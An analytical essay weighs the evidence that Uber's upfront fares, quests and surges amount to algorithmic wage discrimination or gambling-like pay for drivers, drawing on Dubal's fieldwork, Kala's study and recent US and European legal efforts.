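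The Oxford study had no comparison group, and its volunteers came through an organization that campaigns for drivers. The study says it cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as an influx of new drivers. It also didn't test whether Uber bases a driver's pay on what that driver will accept. The TUC nevertheless describes dynamic pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept" and presents the study as the most comprehensive British evidence on such pay. The evidence supports the TUC's more modest statement that two workers may get different amounts for the same task.

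### Testing whether pay follows what drivers accept

The most direct test so far is Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026), a preliminary draft by an economist at Dubal's university. Kala used data on 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers between 2021 and 2025. Uber introduced upfront fares in some states at different times in 2022 and kept the rate card in others, so Kala could compare how pay changed in states with and without the new system. If Uber uses upfront fares to find the lowest pay each driver will accept, drivers who rarely refuse rides should lose the most.

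Kala found this pattern. Average base pay, about $16 a trip, fell after the change, and drivers whose refusal rate was ten percentage points lower lost a further 11 cents a trip, or about $14 a month. Pay also became more unequal between drivers in the markets that switched. But the estimates are shaky, because the draft gives several figures for the average loss, from $0.69 to $2.41 a trip, and the link between refusals and lost pay is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level.

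A more serious problem is that upfront fares changed what drivers could see as well as what Uber could do. Under the rate card, drivers didn't know the fare when they accepted a trip, so they couldn't select rides by price. Suppose Uber now sends two drivers the same ten offers for similar trips, five at $12 and five at $20. A driver who takes them all averages $16 per trip, and one who turns down the $12 trips averages $20. The pay gap between drivers widens even though Uber made them identical offers.

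Kala acknowledges that drivers choose their rides but attributes the wider spread after 2022 to Uber learning about them. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they cover only completed trips. A convincing test would need data on the offers that drivers refused, which Uber has.

In the British results, the drivers who did better under dynamic pricing tended to accept more rides, not fewer. This may be compatible with Kala's finding, since Binns and colleagues measured pay per hour and Kala measured pay per trip, and a driver who accepts a low-paying ride spends less time waiting for a better one. But the British results make it harder to say that the new systems simply penalize drivers for being willing to accept rides.

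### Who gains and who loses

Kala also models when a company would profit from learning what each driver will accept. In the earlier example, one driver would accept a trip for $12 and the other for $16. If the passenger pays $20, offering everyone $16 leaves the company $4 a trip. Offering $12 leaves it $8, but only when the driver accepts, so the lower offer earns the company more on average if more than half of drivers would accept it.

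Over repeated trips, the company also learns from which offers drivers accept. It can start with an offer that only drivers willing to work for $12 will accept, then pay $12 to those who accepted and $16 to those who refused. Drivers who expect this may turn down a decent offer to seem choosy, so the company has to pay them more than $12 at first. If drivers consider only the current trip, sorting them costs the company less and becomes profitable once more than a third of them would take $12.

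In this model the company gains and the driver who would accept the lowest pay loses. Others may benefit too, because the company can attract more choosy drivers by paying them more without raising everyone's pay, and passengers get cheaper rides. Kala estimates that the switch cut passenger fares by $2.88 a trip and drivers' waits between trips by more than a minute and a half. Binns and colleagues report the opposite in Britain, where passengers paid more and drivers waited longer. Kala's comparison with unchanged markets is better suited to isolating the effect of the new system, but it can't show that Uber used it as the model describes.

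Because of these gains, Kala argues against a blanket ban on algorithmic wage setting, and suggests taxing the platforms' profits for the benefit of workers or making it easier for rivals to enter the market. Proposals in several American states focus instead on prohibition and basic notice to workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026).

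Cheaper rides would not answer the objection about fairness. Seniority and merit systems reward something the worker has done. Pay matched to what a driver will accept rewards having other options, so a driver who is behind on rent might get $12 for a trip that would pay a better-off driver $16. Ordinary employers do something similar when they raise an offer to a candidate who has another job waiting. Dubal responds in the NPR interview that a worker can negotiate with a human boss and withhold information. A driver can withhold much less from an app that records every ride accepted or refused.

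## The ride bonus as a gamble: what drivers say about their pay

Pay records can show what drivers earned, but not how they plan a week around offers they cannot predict. Dubal's evidence on that comes from fieldwork she began in 2014, after drivers first protested outside Uber's headquarters. She spent thousands of hours with the organizing drivers, going to their meetings and protests, joining their group calls and text threads, and talking with drivers one at a time. She also took part in their campaigns, speaking at town halls and legislative hearings.

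Drivers who join a protest group are probably unhappier with their pay than those who don't, since a contented weekend driver has little reason to come to a meeting. Dubal also often writes that "many" drivers held a view without saying how many she asked. The fieldwork is good evidence of what drivers complain about and how they reason, but it can't show how common the complaints are. Dependence on the apps did extend beyond activists. A study Dubal cites estimated that most Bay Area drivers in 2019 relied on the work as their main source of income.

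### One ride short

Dubal tells the story of Domingo, an Uber driver, in both the law review and the LPE Blog. Domingo had completed ninety-five of the ninety-six rides he needed for a $100 quest, and he had budgeted the money for groceries. It was ten o'clock at night and he was in a popular area, but he waited forty-five minutes for the last ride.

If Uber spread the $100 bonus evenly over the ninety-six rides, it would pay about $1.04 a ride, and a driver who stopped at ninety-five would collect $98.96. Because the quest pays only at ninety-six, that driver gets none of the bonus, and the last ride alone is worth $100 plus the fare. Suppose Domingo thought at ten o'clock that he had an even chance of a ride in the next half hour. Waiting was worth $50 to him on average, so it made sense to stay even if he was tired. If no ride came, he would have the same reason to stay at half past ten.

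Domingo suspected that the app was passing over him in favor of drivers who were further from a bonus. In the law review, he says it felt as if Uber hoped he would give up and go home, which would have saved the company $100. In the blog post, Dubal describes him as sure that Uber wanted to keep him available for longer. These two motives conflict. Domingo admitted that he had "no way to verify" his suspicion, but the blog post calls the wait "an engineered outcome" without evidence that Uber engineered it.

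Other drivers who had been driving for more than six months had the same suspicion, and Dubal recorded twenty-eight mentions of it between 2020 and 2022. Some drivers may have mentioned it more than once, and those who shared text threads may have picked up the idea from each other.

Chance could produce the same experience. Suppose a ride takes fifteen minutes from acceptance to drop-off and drivers spend 40 percent of their time waiting, so the average wait is ten minutes. If requests arrive at random, about 1.1 percent of waits last longer than forty-five minutes (e^−4.5), and a driver who completes ninety-six rides a week has roughly one such wait every week. Few drivers would remember it if it came before the fortieth ride, but they would have more reason to if it came before the ninety-sixth, when $100 is at risk. The calculation is rough, and a long wait should be less likely in a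 popular area. Uber has the data for a proper test, which would compare the waits of drivers who are one ride short of a target with those of nearby drivers who have no quest.

### Unfairness, trickery and the casino

Adil, a Syrian refugee with a wife and five children to support, took out a loan, bought a car and started driving for Uber after friends showed him screenshots of their earnings. He lived two hours from San Francisco and worked there three days in a row, sleeping in the car when he was tired. When Dubal interviewed him in 2016, he couldn't cover his rent and was close to losing the car. He was troubled by what other drivers earned. "My friends they make it, so I keep going," he said.

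Nicole Moore, a leader of Rideshare Drivers United, said she made about $200 a day when she began driving for Lyft to keep up with a bad mortgage. Within two months she was making $150, and later she struggled to make $100, so she added another day of driving each week. She called this "fundamentally unfair."

Neither account establishes that drivers got unequal pay for equal work. Adil's friends may have driven at better hours, and other drivers' receipts are a poor guide to normal pay. Ben, another organizer, told Dubal that drivers share screenshots of their two or three best rides. A driver who compares those with his own ordinary week is likely to think he is doing something wrong. Dubal found that many drivers did blame themselves, and she thinks the comparisons set drivers against one another and make organizing harder.

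Drivers also complain that the companies trick them. Derrick, who often worked at the San Francisco airport, said the app would show fares there at three times the normal rate when no flights were coming in. Drivers would hurry over, the waiting lot would fill up, and the surge would vanish. He learned to ignore surges, and he said a woman who worked for Uber had advised him to. Other drivers checked a second app to see whether demand was real, or texted one another warnings about "fake" surges.

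A real surge would also disappear once enough drivers arrived. The missing flights are better evidence, although Uber may have expected passengers that Derrick didn't. Dubal cites a 2019 paper by two management researchers, Harish Guda and Upender Subramanian, who proposed that platforms misreport demand to influence where drivers go. Their paper makes the drivers' suspicion more reasonable, but it doesn't show that Uber misreported demand.

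Ben compared the work to gambling, in which "the house always wins." He said drivers accept every ride, even one that loses them money, because they always think they are about to hit the jackpot. Moore spoke of "casino mechanics" and believed the companies send drivers an occasional good ride, perhaps one a week that clears $40 after expenses, to keep them from quitting.

The work felt like a casino to the five drivers because they had no published rule for predicting bonuses, surges or the supply of rides. Hidden fare formulas can't explain the feeling, because all five spoke to Dubal before Uber dropped its California rate card in the autumn of 2022.

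### How far the comparison with gambling holds

Researchers often describe app work as "gamification," the use of points, badges and challenges to make dull tasks more absorbing. Dubal prefers the word "gambling" because the challenges affect what drivers earn and leave them with the financial risk. She writes that drivers find the uncertain rules and payouts similar to gambling even if they aren't addicted, and she doesn't claim that they are.

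She borrows two ideas to explain what is wrong with this. The first is the sociologist Ulrich Beck's "manufactured uncertainties," risks that society creates and individuals cannot avoid. A driver's income also varies with the weather, which nobody controls, but Uber chose to make the quest all-or-nothing when it could have paid $1.04 a ride. The second is "cruel optimism," the theorist Lauren Berlant's term for wanting something that is an obstacle to one's flourishing. Adil's hope of earning what his friends earned kept him in a job that no longer covered his rent.

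Roulette is a useful comparison because its rules are simple.

| | Roulette | A $100 quest | A surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Money on the table | Time, gas and wear on the car, though every ride still pays a fare | The unpaid drive to the area |
| Odds | Fixed and known | Unknown; they depend on the driver's effort and on which rides Uber sends | Unknown; they depend partly on how many other drivers go |
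| Payout | Fixed before the bet | Fixed in advance, all or nothing | Shown on the map, but it may be gone on arrival |
| Who sets the terms? | The casino, for everyone at the table | Uber, which offers different drivers different quests | Uber; drivers report different amounts |

The comparison with roulette is weakest on what a driver can lose. A roulette player who loses gets nothing back, but a driver who misses a quest keeps the fares from ninety-five rides. Roulette players lose money on average, while even the lowest estimate of drivers' earnings is $6.20 an hour. Drivers, unlike roulette players, can also improve with practice, as Cook and colleagues found when they compared experienced Uber drivers with new ones. But Dubal's drivers found that a technique they relied on could stop working when the company changed the system.

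The gambling comparison is too kind to Uber because it understates the company's control over the terms. An honest roulette wheel gives a player who is one win away from paying the rent the same odds as anyone else. Uber records how close each driver is to a bonus, and it decides who gets the next ride. There is no good evidence that it uses those records to assign rides, but drivers have to trust that it doesn't. A casino's customers can also stop playing without losing their livelihood.

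### Does it matter whether the suspicions are true?

A driver can feel manipulated even by software that treats everyone alike, but Dubal replies that uncertainty is itself a harm. Carlos, a driver and organizer from Cuba, told her that he wanted a real living wage and also "some predictability." Even if Domingo's last ride was late purely by chance, he was no better able to plan his grocery shopping.

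This reply works for the complaint about gambling but not the one about trickery. The claim that Uber fakes surges is an accusation of deception, and if the surges were real, it is false, however anxious they made the drivers.

Drivers may also put up with uncertain pay because they can choose their hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used Uber's records to estimate the lowest pay drivers would accept from hour to hour. They concluded that drivers' gain above that minimum was more than twice what it would have been under a less flexible arrangement. This is strong evidence that drivers value choosing their hours, but it doesn't show that they like uncertain pay. The gain is also fragile, because a company that learned each driver's minimum could keep much of it.

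Quests also make flexible hours less useful. A driver with ninety-five rides can go home, but loses $100 by doing so. Dubal goes further in her Equitable Growth summary, calling gig work "far from flexible." That is an exaggeration, since many of the drivers she studied chose the work to escape fixed schedules.

Drivers in Europe have made similar complaints more recently. Worker Info Exchange International has brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The group says affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. It argues that Uber's pay system broke privacy laws and pushed down earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

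The group's page for recruiting claimants, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, lists longer waits, unpredictable shifts and lower pay. An organization looking for claimants will mostly hear from drivers who feel they have lost out, so the suit has the same weakness as Dubal's fieldwork. It does show that drivers outside California have these complaints too.

### Why Dubal wants more than a wage floor or disclosure

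Many of the drivers' groups have demanded a minimum wage. Dubal supports one but argues that a company could still offer quests and surges on top of it. Suppose each of Domingo's rides pays $8 and takes twenty-five minutes, including the wait. Ninety-six rides then take forty hours and pay $768, or $868 with the bonus. A minimum wage of $15 per logged hour would guarantee him $600. He has already earned more than that before the last ride, so missing it still costs him $108.

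Dubal's argument is weaker when the pay floor is high, and the size of the floor matters more than she acknowledges. At $25 an hour, Domingo would be guaranteed $1,000 for 40 hours. If bonuses counted toward that guarantee, the last ride would make no difference to his pay, and he would in effect be working for an hourly wage.

Other campaigners have tried to make the companies explain their formulas. James Farrar, a former Uber driver who helped win the British case on drivers' rights, founded the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange to obtain drivers' data under European privacy law. He wants to know what Uber has inferred about each driver and how that affects earnings. A Dutch court first rejected the drivers' request for this information, finding that they merely wished to "gain insight" into how Uber used the data. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court overturned that decision and ordered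 Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data to set upfront pay.

Dubal considers such cases essential but doesn't expect them to change how companies pay. Companies can revise a formula much faster than a court can order its disclosure, so what drivers learn may already be out of date. Drivers also need the power to change a rule, which disclosure doesn't give them. Domingo would still have to wait even if Uber disclosed that it slowed down rides for drivers near a bonus.

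She has similar doubts about data cooperatives, in which drivers pool their records. One, the Driver's Seat Cooperative, helped produce the $6.20 estimate and lets drivers work out their hourly earnings. But its automatic tracking depends on Argyle, a data broker that sells information about gig workers. Dubal worries that companies could use such data to deny drivers credit or sell them predatory loans.

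Dubal is right that disclosure does not raise anyone's pay, but she may undervalue it as evidence. Records of which rides Uber offered to whom could show whether Domingo's suspicion was correct, which eight years of fieldwork could not do. The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting regulators inspect a "decision trail" for workplace pay systems, covering the data and rules behind each person's pay and any later changes. Regulators are better placed than drivers to keep up with a changing formula. They could use the trail to enforce existing law, but that law may not forbid an all-or-nothing bonus.

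### A ban that drivers could not sign away

Dubal therefore proposes a non-waivable ban on algorithmic wage discrimination. If workers could waive the ban, Uber might put a waiver in the terms that drivers must accept before they log in.

She sketches a rule for ride-hailing and food delivery under which pay would depend only on distance, driving time, location and time of day, above a uniform hourly floor. A company could still pay extra for Friday nights downtown, but it could not base pay on which rides a driver had refused before. The rule would also end quests, because the number of rides a driver has completed is not one of the permitted factors. On a strict reading, it would also end the extra dollar a ride that Uber says it gives drivers of electric cars. Surges would have to follow the place and the hour instead of live demand, which might leave passengers stranded after an unexpected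 storm. The rule limits what goes into the formula but does not by itself require the company to publish it, so a driver might still be unable to check a fare.

Dubal cites as a precedent the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which bars sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods. Uber says its drivers are customers for its technology, and Dubal argues that if they are, paying them different amounts violates the spirit of that law. She acknowledges that the Act may not cover services. In 2022, members of Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber under California antitrust law to end pay based on "hidden algorithms." Dubal thinks a statute is still necessary because a victory would bind only the defendants.

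Dubal leaves much of that statute open. She asks whether it should apply only to companies that dominate their market, as the law professor Zephyr Teachout has suggested, and whether it should cover every industry. She also asks whether a company could let an algorithm raise and lower pay if it did so equally for all workers, and whether it could offer digital bonuses if every worker got the same ones.

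Dubal objects both to unequal pay and to gambling, which makes it hard to decide which bonuses to ban. If Uber offered every driver the same $100 for ninety-six rides, the offers would be equal, but Domingo would still be waiting at ten o'clock for his last ride. Paying every driver an extra $1.04 a ride would meet both objections. A ban on unequal offers alone would permit the $100 bonus, while a ban on every digital bonus would rule out the per-ride payment, which does little harm.

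Colorado's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 against using surveillance data to set individual wages or prices, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2 (Colorado General Assembly, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*, 2026). Two bills that covered only wages went to committee in February: the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Wages* (2026). Measures that passed in the autumn dealt with matters other than setting wages. The New York City Council banned personalized prices (Kim, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, 2026), and California's four new workplace laws cover dismissals, layoffs and surveillance (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

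The Colorado bill was milder than the ban Dubal proposes. It would have let companies set individual wages based solely on a worker's seniority or tasks, as long as they told workers what data they used and how. A quest that counted only completed rides might have remained legal. Polis called the bill too broad and warned that it could discourage discounts for consumers, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). The concern about discounts applies to the bill's pricing rules, not its wage rules.
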